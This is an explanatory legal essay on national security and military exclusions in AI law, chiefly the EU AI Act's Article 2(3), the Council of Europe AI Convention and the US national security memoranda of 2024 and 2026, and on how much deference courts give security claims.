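# National security carve-outs in AI regulation and how much deference they deserve

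## What is a national security carve-out, and what does deference mean?

A national security carve-out is a provision that frees military, defence or national security activities from some or all of the duties in a law. Laws on artificial intelligence commonly contain one. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has one, as does the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, an international treaty. Because of a carve-out, the same software for matching faces in a live camera feed against a list could be subject to different duties depending on who uses it.

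The same live face recognition software can fall under different rules depending on who uses it and why. Suppose a shopping mall runs it to spot known shoplifters. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) place this use in the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which carries a set of requirements for the maker and the user. Data protection law also applies and can be stricter. The Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket against its plan to use live face recognition to deter shoplifting, because the shop had neither its customers' explicit consent nor any other legal ground for processing their faces. If the police ask the mall to run the same search for them, the purpose becomes law enforcement, and the Act bans it because shoplifting is not among the crimes for which police may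 use live face recognition in public places. If an intelligence agency runs the software to gather intelligence, or hires a private company to do so, the Act does not apply at all.

In practice the contrast is a little less sharp. The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose preamble appears in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed them, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for standalone systems. For now, the mall mainly has to follow data protection law, while the intelligence agency is still subject to national law and human rights treaties. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can settle what the Act means.

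The mall and the agency differ on whether a law applies. Where a law does apply, a court still has to decide how strictly to review the state's claim that security required what it did. Deference is the weight a court gives to a government's own judgment instead of deciding the matter afresh, and the standard of review is how closely the court examines the decision. Whether a law applies does not settle how much a court should defer. A statute that binds a security service can change very little if judges accept whatever officials tell them, while a service exempt from a statute can still face close review under a constitution or a human rights treaty.

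National security carve-outs predate AI. Donohue (2026), in the Stanford Law Review, traces those in the American Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Act has a secrecy clause, exceptions for military, naval and foreign affairs, and further exceptions in its definition of an "agency".

### Four legal devices

"Exemption", "exception" and "derogation" have different meanings, and the differences determine who has to prove what. Lawyers and officials often use the three terms interchangeably.

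A scope exclusion takes an activity out of the law. The state need not show that its measure was necessary or proportionate, because it had no duty under that law. The only question left is whether the activity belongs to the excluded category. A court can decide that, and one has done so in a face recognition case. Clearview AI, an American company, collects images of faces from the public internet, holds tens of billions of them in a searchable database, and sells access to clients in national security and law enforcement. Britain's data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million. Clearview argued that data protection law did not cover its work because that work was closely tied to the core functions of foreign states, and a first tribunal agreed that the law did not apply.

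On appeal, three Upper Tribunal judges reached the opposite conclusion. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) held that the exclusion covers only activities over which states have reserved control to themselves. A private company's own data processing does not qualify merely because its clients are security agencies. The judges based this on the meaning of the exclusion's words, without asking whether anyone's security needed the database, and sent the case back for a decision on the merits. Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (Crane, 2026) describes that appeal as a dispute about the law's territorial reach, and *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 19 to 21 October 2026. News outlets had reported no judgment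 by early December. The tribunal's reasoning would not apply neatly to the AI Act, whose exclusion expressly covers private entities as well as public ones.

Under an exception, by contrast, the law applies and the state must justify departing from it. *The evolution of the public security defence in EU free movement law* gives a standard example. EU countries may not restrict trade in goods with one another, but Article 36 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows restrictions justified by public security, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The government must prove that its restriction meets these conditions, and a court can examine each one. The Court of Justice reads such provisions narrowly. In a judgment reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the Court refused to read an unwritten, general exception for public security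 into the treaties.

The European Database of Asylum Law's *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* covers an April 2020 judgment on how much a government must show when it invokes internal security. The three countries had failed to carry out EU decisions on relocating asylum seekers, and unsuccessfully relied on a treaty article about law and order and internal security. A commentary from the Belgian university UCLouvain explains that a government cannot invoke that article for general prevention, but has to connect the danger to a particular case.

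A self-judging clause in a treaty shifts much of that burden away from the state by letting it do what it considers necessary for its own security. The best-known example is in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world's main treaty on trade in goods, under which a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". If the clause covered only "necessary" measures, a court would decide what was necessary, but this wording leaves that decision to the state.

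It has long been disputed whether a court may review the claim at all. Some governments, including the United States, have maintained that invoking such a clause ends the case. *Self-judging security exception clause as a kind of carte blanche*, an article on investment treaties, argues instead that the tribunal keeps its jurisdiction and should check that the state used the clause in good faith. International courts have mostly taken this second view. The state then has to prove much less than under an ordinary exception, but it still has to explain why it invoked the clause.

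Emergency derogation is the only one of these devices that the state must announce. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some of its duties in wartime or in another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes the power as "temporary, limited and supervised". The Court's *Guide on Article 15 of the Convention* (2023) lists the conditions: the situation must strictly require each measure, the measure must be consistent with the state's other international obligations, the government may not derogate from certain rights, and it must give notice of what it is doing. The Court can examine both the emergency and the response to it. A scope exclusion, by contrast, is permanent and needs no emergency, and a security service can rely on it without telling anyone.

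### A scale of review

Standards of review range from no check at all to a court deciding every question for itself. At the most deferential end, the state's word is final. Under a footnote to the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" once a party has invoked the security clause. The American state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court, often has a similar result. Courts do consider whether the government may withhold the information, but Trenga (2018) observes that a successful claim of privilege typically ends even a strong lawsuit.

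One step up is good-faith review, in which the court asks whether the government honestly acted for the reason it gave, but not whether the decision was wise. American courts reviewing federal agencies start from roughly this position. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026), a challenger who wants a judge to look behind an agency's stated reasons needs a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". An unexplained break with the agency's usual practice, contradictions in the official record, or revealing public statements by officials can help make that showing.

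A plausibility standard also checks whether the measure fits the danger. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine. It required the measures to bear at least a plausible relation to the security interest Russia had named, and found that they did.

Proportionality is a good deal more demanding. The court asks whether a measure serves a legitimate aim and restricts rights no more than that aim warrants. An Advocate General, an official who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, applied this standard in March 2026 to limits on telecoms equipment. In the account in Mondaq's *EU court to clarify EU boundaries on national security measures*, the government must demonstrate a risk that is "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious", and a general suspicion based on the manufacturer's home country will not do. (An opinion of this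 kind does not bind the Court.)

The top of the scale is full reassessment, where the court decides the question itself and owes no deference to the government's view. The Clearview judges did this with the meaning of the exclusion. The trade panel in the Russian case determined for itself whether an emergency in international relations existed, then applied the lighter test of plausibility to what Russia had done about it. That combination is fairly common. A standard of review applies to a particular question, and one case can contain several, so "the court deferred" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the question. The European Court of Human Rights makes the scale more fluid still through the "margin of appreciation", the room it leaves states to judge what a situation requires.

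The lowest step on the scale, from no review to a good faith test, may be the most important. A good faith test requires a government to put a reason on record, which an opponent can then compare with the facts. The practical difference can still look tiny, since governments usually win under both.

### Four purposes

Much depends on which of four labels fits an activity. The most familiar, military and defence purposes, covers the preparation and use of armed force. *Recital 24*, part of the AI Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, links the exclusion of these purposes to the fact that defence policy is already subject to public international law.

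National security is a broad category, but it does not cover everything a government finds important. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice tied it to protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", which includes preventing terrorism. The Court has held that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it.

Public security sounds nearly the same as national security. EU law describes it as protection against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, such as the working of its institutions or the survival of the population. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that the Court treats a threat to national security as grave and either present or foreseeable, while public security deals with the general and permanent risk of disturbances and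 serious crime. Law enforcement means preventing, detecting, investigating and prosecuting crimes and carrying out sentences. The AI Act's definition also includes protection against threats to public security.

The AI Act excludes military and national security purposes but covers public security and law enforcement. The boundary therefore falls where the definitions are hardest to tell apart, and terrorism belongs on both sides of it. Police who want to use live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack normally need advance authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, while an intelligence service worried about the same attack needs none under the Act. Verfassungsblog also points out that when developers put a system on the market, they cannot know whether a future threat will be of the grave and foreseeable kind or the general kind.

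An activity that serves both national security and other purposes tends to fall under the Act. In one European Commission example, police scan faces outside a football stadium against a watchlist that combines crime suspects, people of possible interest to intelligence services, and vulnerable people with mental health problems. The Commission treats the whole operation as law enforcement, even though the list includes some intelligence targets, and as unlawful, because the list is too unspecific and has no link to the match. Likewise, a company that sells one face recognition system for both law enforcement and national security is selling a dual-use system and must meet the Act's requirements, though the Act still does not cover an intelligence agency's own use of that system.

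### The reasons governments give

Governments in the EU argue that Union law lacks the competence to regulate national security, because the member states kept responsibility for it in the treaties that gave the Union its powers. Governments also argue that registering, documenting or litigating a security system would reveal its capabilities to adversaries. They cite the expertise of ministers and intelligence officers, who see threat information that judges and regulators do not and have experience in reading it. They also say they may need to act on a threat before an approval procedure or court hearing is finished. Another reason they give is competition with rivals. Afsah writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security* that AI's capabilities "cannot be ignored by states in a competitive, anarchic international system".

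These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. The competence argument concerns which legislature may write the rules, so it has no bearing on how a national parliament should treat its own security services. Expertise is a reason for courts to show restraint, which they can do even when a law applies in full. Governments use secrecy, speed and rivalry to argue for both exclusion and deference.

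## What does the EU AI Act leave out, and what stays in?

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses from the law. Of the reasons governments give for such exclusions, competence did the most to shape this one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act incorporating this year's changes, gives the current text, which has three subparagraphs with different functions.

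The first subparagraph divides power between the Union and its member states. The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law, and it leaves national security to the member states, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. The subparagraph does not mention AI systems, and this omission matters for AI models.

The second exclusion has the most practical effect. It exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". To that extent, none of the Act applies, not even its outright bans. Article 5, for instance, prohibits building a face recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. An intelligence service that does this purely for national security does not breach the Act, though it may well breach other law.

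The third subparagraph deals with foreign suppliers. Suppose an American contractor analyses satellite images on servers in Virginia and sends a list of suspected artillery positions to a European army. The contractor would ordinarily have to comply with the Act, because Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output. The third subparagraph exempts the contractor if the output is used in the EU exclusively for military or national security purposes.

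### Why purpose decides

The words "where and in so far" mean that the exclusion applies to activities, not products. The Act regulates three activities: placing a system on the market (the first commercial supply in the EU), putting it into service (supply for first use, or a developer's own use) and using it. The Act can therefore bind the maker of a dual-use system without binding a spy agency that buys it.

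"Exclusively" is the strictest word in the paragraph. Recital 24, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not use the word but describes its effect in specific cases. A seller must comply with the Act if its system has even one civilian or police purpose. If a system belonging to an army or intelligence service is used for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that work, and whoever is using the system must make it comply unless it already does.

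The phrase "with or without modification" covers commercial products put to military use. An army may use such a product as sold or rebuild it, and the Act does not apply to the army's use either way. Without those words, an army that rebuilt a product could take on its maker's legal duties, because Article 25 gives those duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

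The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so private contractors can benefit from it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), it depends on the purposes or uses of the system, not on who carries out the activity. The same test can bring security and defence bodies under the Act. An intelligence service that runs a face search for a robbery squad is covered, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police. A defence ministry that used AI to screen applicants for canteen jobs would struggle to show that the purpose was exclusively military.

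The first subparagraph refers to bodies that a member state has "entrusted" with security tasks, but the second has no such condition. On a literal reading, a port operator that scans faces on its own initiative could claim a national security purpose. The European Commission refers to private operators entrusted by the member states, which suggests a narrower reading, but no court has ruled on the point.

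When a system is sold, its maker largely determines its purpose. The Act defines "intended purpose" by the maker's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a brochure that mentions shopping centres as well as national security is evidence that the exclusion does not apply. There is much less evidence of purpose when an agency uses a system itself, because an agency outside the Act does not have to notify anyone under it. According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission and national authorities are likely to enforce the boundary of the exclusion until a case reaches the Court of Justice, and their approaches are likely to differ from country to country.

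The exclusion does not cover the EU's own security bodies. The European Commission says the Act applies to the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. This is consistent with Article 2(3), which protects the competences of member states, because neither agency belongs to a member state.

### Two justifications

Recital 24 gives different reasons for the military and national security exclusions, although both start from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. For the military exclusion, it cites public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For the national security exclusion, it cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security activities and the national rules that apply to them.

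One justification relies on international law and the other on domestic law. Both assume that the law they rely on offers something useful. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), from the European think tank CFG, questions this assumption for military AI, arguing that international humanitarian law applies in principle but has no provisions tailored to algorithmic decisions in combat. It also argues that defence is becoming harder to treat as a purely national matter now that EU members fund and buy military AI together.

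The national security justification has a different weakness. Domestic rules on intelligence services vary, but Article 2(3) gives a state with detailed legislation and an active supervisor the same exclusion as a state with neither.

### How the exclusion grew

The exclusion was much narrower in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which left out only AI systems for exclusively military purposes. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, extended the exclusion to defence and national security in the position it adopted in December 2022.

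In Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the wording of the AI Act's national security exclusion to a draft regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. Governments tried to insert an almost identical clause into that draft in 2021, in response to a 2020 Court of Justice ruling. Vogiatzoglou thinks the AI Act's version conflicts with that ruling.

France was the most insistent defender of the exclusion. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes for 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The word "maintained" suggests that the Council's draft already contained the exclusion. Eight other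 governments backed France at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

The last round of talks with the European Parliament began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. An official who was there recalled that the negotiators only reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night of talks. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a Parliament source said of the security exclusion. The minutes are good evidence of what each government wanted. The evidence for how Parliament gave way is weaker because it comes from participants who would not be named.

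Civil society groups objected to the national security exclusion while the Act was still being negotiated. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned of a "huge regulatory gap". After the Act passed, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology also criticised the exclusion. According to Verfassungsblog, critics fear that governments will invoke national security for other matters, especially border management, and the lack of a shared definition across member states makes this easier.

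Policing a march is normally law enforcement, which the European Commission treats as inside the Act, so Maggiore and colleagues overstate the exemption when they write that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. To avoid the Act, a government would have to maintain that it was watching a climate march solely for national security. It is fair to worry about whether anyone would test that claim in time. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer quoted in the same article, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less reassured because oversight mostly starts after the violation and the people affected are often in no position to complain.

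### The 2026 amendment and the current dates

Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but left the exclusion in Article 2(3) unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrites Article 2(2) on regulated products and Article 2(7) on data protection, and adds Article 2(13) on overlapping product rules. For security uses, it changes the dates when duties take effect for systems that fall outside the exclusion.

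| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The rules on scope, including Article 2(3), and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as biometrics, policing and border control |
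| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk duties were delayed largely because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026.

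### One system, four situations

If a company sells live face recognition software only to the domestic intelligence service of an EU country, and its manuals and contracts describe only intelligence work, the Act covers neither the sale nor the use. Under the Act, the company does not have to assess risks, document its training data or have the product checked, and the service does not need authorisation to use it.

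Then the service lends the software to the police for a weekend, to look for a murder suspect at railway stations. Even temporary use for law enforcement brings the system under the Act, and the European Commission says the police must check that it complies before they switch it on. Live face recognition in public places has been illegal for police since February 2025 unless a narrow exception applies. The search for a murder suspect can qualify, but only if national law allows it, a judge or independent authority has approved it, and the police have assessed its effect on fundamental rights. If the police kept the software and ran it on recorded footage, the high-risk duties would start in December 2027 at the earliest, and an older system intended for public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply.

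The earlier exclusion also matters here, because the police have to vouch for a product whose maker never had to produce the evidence. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues in Besliu (2026), *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that checking a system only when it enters civilian use is too late, since regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed.

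Next the company sells the same software to a football stadium that wants to keep out banned fans. The software is now a dual-use system, so the company must make it comply with the Act. The stadium takes on the duties of a user, and the intelligence service can keep using the software as before.

Verfassungsblog concludes that suppliers in this position will have to build at least two versions, one compliant and one not. That seems too strong. Recital 24 allows a security agency to use a compliant product, so one version can serve both customers. A second version makes sense only if the agency wants a function that the Act forbids or restricts, or if compliance would make the product unsuitable for intelligence work.

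Under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. The preamble requires only that one unit was "lawfully placed on the market or put into service" before that date. It does not specify whether a unit sold to an intelligence service can count, given that the Act never governed such sales. If it can, a company could sell one copy to an intelligence service in 2027 and the same product to stadiums in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

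Finally, suppose the company rebuilds its software on a commercial general-purpose model, the Act's term for a model that can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. Another firm makes the model and sells it to everybody. If the rebuilt product goes only to the intelligence service, the Act doesn't cover the product but still covers the model, and the firm behind the model owes the same duties as before. If the product also goes to the stadium, the Act covers both. A national authority then supervises the product, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, supervises the model. If one company had made both, the AI Office would generally supervise both under the 2026 amendment, except where a police or border authority is itself the provider.

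### Does the exclusion cover models?

The last variant depends on the distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained network. A system combines one or more models with an interface, tools and permissions, and is what people use. The second and third subparagraphs of Article 2(3) refer only to "AI systems", while Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which exclude research, refer to "AI systems or AI models". The 2026 amendment kept this difference, according to Osborne Clarke's text.

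It is fairly clear that a frontier developer that sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry still has duties under the Act for that model. The developer has to keep technical documentation, and if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, it has to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Act does not cover what the ministry does with the resulting system.

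It is hard to tell whether the Act covers a model built only for a defence ministry. The military exclusion does not mention models, and the legislators evidently knew how to write "or AI models" when they meant to cover them. Delivering a finished system instead might not take the supplier's model outside the Act, because Recital 97 treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer has built it into a system and supplied that system.

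On the other side, the first subparagraph is not limited to systems, so a state could argue that a model made for its intelligence service or army falls in an area outside the scope of Union law. It would also be strange for the Act to exempt a weapon's targeting system but regulate the model inside it. Models may have been left out only because the exclusion's wording took shape in the Council before legislators had settled the chapter on general-purpose models. No court has ruled on this. It is safer for a developer with commercial customers to assume that the model duties apply, while one that works only for the military can reasonably argue that they do not.

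Even in the clearer case, a regulator may learn little about the military product from the duties. A ministry may want a version trained further on classified data, or one that no longer refuses certain requests. Documents about the public model would not describe how such a version behaves.

### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before making it available to the public. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes whether the Act covers this stage as an open question. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

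Article 2(8) excludes research and testing until the developer places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In an example from the European Commission, a town that wants to try out face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must either comply with the Act in full or use one of the Act's special testing regimes.

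The position changes once the developer's staff start to rely on a system for real work. "Putting into service" includes supply "for own use in the Union", and the definition does not require an outside customer. Pistillo therefore reads the Act as covering internal systems. A company whose Dublin office ranks job applicants with an unreleased system would be a straightforward case. Article 2(1)(c) also covers a foreign developer if people use its system's output in the Union. An American laboratory that uses an internal system for research in California and passes the results to colleagues in Paris could fall under it.

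The trigger is narrower for general-purpose models, which the Act covers when a provider places them on the market; "own use" is not part of that test. Under Recital 97, a company's own model should be exempt from the model duties only if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service to others and nobody's rights are affected. Pistillo's main answer to this narrower reading is the practical point that a frontier model is of little use to its developer until somebody gives it tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system.

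That leaves Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models specifically developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and ..." A developer that has AI agents write the training code for its next model will want to rely on this exclusion. A general-purpose system would have difficulty meeting the "sole purpose" condition, particularly if the developer also uses it for legal work. But an agent built only for AI research might meet it, and that kind of agent most worries people who fear AI systems improving their successors without adequate human control.

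For a developer with a defence contract, two exclusions can apply in sequence. Article 2(8) excludes the system while the developer is building it, and Article 2(3) excludes it from delivery onward. A system made solely for a ministry could go from first experiment to deployment without the Act applying to it, unless the gap in the wording on models brings the model back under the Act.

### From defence and intelligence into policing

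Critics of Article 2(3) often warn that technology built outside the Act will spread to civilian use. The best European example of a product used both inside and outside the Act's scope is Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, which first became known for its work with intelligence agencies. According to CFG, Europol, French intelligence, German state police forces and Frontex all use it. CFG reports this second-hand and gives no dates or contracts, so its account is better evidence that the product has spread than of how each body uses it now.

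CFG also claims that the Act does not apply when these agencies invoke national security. That is right for French intelligence but much less accurate for the others, since the Commission says the Act covers Europol and Frontex, and German state police mostly do law enforcement. Intelligence agencies and police can both use a single platform such as Gotham, but the Act separates the two uses on paper.

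The evidence from the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for military research, is weaker. Besliu describes two of its projects. FaRADAI, an €18 million project that includes the German sensor maker HENSOLDT, develops AI that adapts to military settings where data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also make products with civilian uses. Indra markets its IndraMind platform for both defence operations and civil infrastructure, and HENSOLDT has mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft.

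Besliu establishes that both companies could transfer technology from these projects to civilian use, and that neither has explained what internal controls would prevent it. But she doesn't document any such transfer. HENSOLDT told her that neither the computers nor the sensors had gone into civilian use, and she reports no case of software from either project reaching a police force or a border.

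Clearview AI, which Besliu's interviewees also mention, went the other way, starting as a commercial product and then finding customers in government. Verfassungsblog cites research suggesting that useful AI usually starts with commercial providers and moves into military systems later. When it does, the Act exempts the military user but still binds the commercial seller.

Fears that governments will abuse the national security label also exceed the evidence so far. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* discusses Hungary's use of face recognition, which three civil liberties groups argue violates the AI Act. They have urged the Commission to take action. Hungary had not invoked national security to defend the practice when the article appeared, so the case shows only how a government might use the exclusion.

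Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that military AI is developed under rules, because armed forces impose procurement, certification and operational standards that suppliers cannot avoid in practice. But those standards test whether a system suits a military purpose, and Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubts that systems trained on classified or operationally biased data would later meet civilian requirements. The disagreement is harder to settle because, as Besliu found, no single EU institution has the authority to track the systems after a Defence Fund project ends. A Commission spokesperson described the fund as an instrument for research and development that "does not go further than that".

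## What governs military and security AI where the general rules stop?

The EU AI Act leaves military and national security uses to other law, and how much that law regulates them varies widely. Some legislators exclude these uses without providing any other rules for them. The Council of Europe's AI treaty exempts national security work on an understanding about how states will conduct it. The United States wrote separate rules for its security agencies, and President Trump replaced those rules in June 2026.

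### Exclusion with nothing in its place

The Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, excludes "matters relating to national defence" in one sentence, Article 3(4). The wording comes from the Council's founding Statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit, so the exclusion reflects that limit more than any view about military AI.

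The defence exemption in the Council of Europe's AI Convention is wider than the EU's because it does not require an exclusively military purpose. The AI Act probably covers a defence ministry's software for screening canteen staff, but the same software could well be exempt from the Convention as a matter relating to defence. The Council of Europe notes in its explanatory report that international law can still cover defence AI, but it does not say which rules.

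South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI that is built and used solely for defence or national security. "Solely" means much the same as "exclusively" in the EU Act, but the Korean law leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which AI qualifies. Korean suppliers can therefore check in advance whether their AI is excluded, which European suppliers cannot do, but the government that benefits from the exclusion also decides what it covers.

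### Exclusion on an understanding

The Convention treats national security differently from defence. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions and processes. The EU Act has no such proviso.

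The explanatory report gives the proviso some content. Security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Where the relevant human rights treaty demands it, they must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Dual-use systems stay inside the Convention for their other uses. So does ordinary police work, though only "if and insofar as" national security interests are not at stake, and that leaves counter-terrorism as hard to place as it is under the EU Act. (The report is an aid to reading the treaty and has no binding force.)

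It is unclear what happens when a state breaks the understanding. If the understanding is a condition, a service that spies unlawfully loses the exclusion, and the Convention's duties on transparency, oversight and accountability apply to it. Alternatively, the clause may only restate duties that states already have. The European Commission (2025) leans towards this second reading when it writes that security activities "must be, in any case" consistent with human rights law. Either way, somebody would first have to establish the breach under another treaty, because the Convention has a follow-up mechanism but no court.

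Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". That is fair as a description of the Framework Convention's own duties but less fair to the proviso, whose value depends on which state invokes it. States must ratify the European Convention on Human Rights to join the Council of Europe, as *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a paper from the Council's conference of NGOs (CINGO), pointed out during the drafting. For member states, the proviso therefore refers to law that the European Court of Human Rights enforces. The United States, Canada and Japan have also signed the Framework Convention, but no comparable court has jurisdiction over them.

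The argument is theoretical for now because the treaty has too few ratifications to take effect. It needs five, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member.

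### The American rulebook of 2024

General US guidance on federal agencies' use of AI does not cover "national security systems", the legal term for computer systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons. President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25, of October 2024, came with a framework for those systems. No other government had published anything as detailed about its own security uses of AI.

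The framework sorted AI uses by their potential effects on people and prohibited some of them. An agency could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. The framework allowed a second group, "high-impact" uses, under extra safeguards. These included identifying someone in real time from biometric data alone so that soldiers or police could act, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist.

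Before relying on a high-impact system, an agency had to meet minimum practices. It had to document the system's purpose, expected benefit and risks, check the quality of the data, test the system in realistic conditions, and have someone who had not built it review it. Operators needed training, and staff needed a way to report misuse. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that complying would increase risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

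Several of the framework's prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and the agencies did their own classifying, testing and waiving. Like most presidential directives, the memorandum gave nobody a right to sue. Even so, an inspector general or a congressional committee could have asked for a specific document, such as the risk assessment for a named system, and drawn conclusions if there was none.

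### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet, calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

Agencies must still obey the Constitution and privacy law and test their systems, and their heads remain accountable. The AI that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

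Beyond that sentence, the new text drops the list of prohibited uses, the high-impact category and the minimum practices. The privacy group EPIC objects that agencies receive little information on how to protect Americans' rights in practice. The memorandum ordered two documents that may supply some of what is missing, both by early September 2026. One is a new governance policy for national security systems, to be as consistent as appropriate with the civilian rules, and the other is a classified annex. A classified annex can bind an agency as tightly as a public framework, but nobody outside can hold the agency to it.

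The new memorandum focuses most on suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Waivers of up to a year let agencies keep such suppliers, whereas waivers under the 2024 framework released agencies from safeguards.

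The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the termination clause is aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is a sensible inference, but usage limits do not appear in the text, and the clause applies only to a repeated pattern of conduct. As worded, it would also cover a company that repeatedly built ideological bias into its models.

Observers disagree about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) finds a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and an executive order on AI security issued the same week. They disagree partly because they address different issues. The US government has become more careful about protecting its AI systems from unauthorized access and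 theft. But *Speed Over Caution* is more convincing about the treatment of people affected by those systems. "Controllability" in the memorandum means the ability to monitor and correct a system, and an agency could have full control in that sense even if the system picks the wrong people.

### Weapons and contracts

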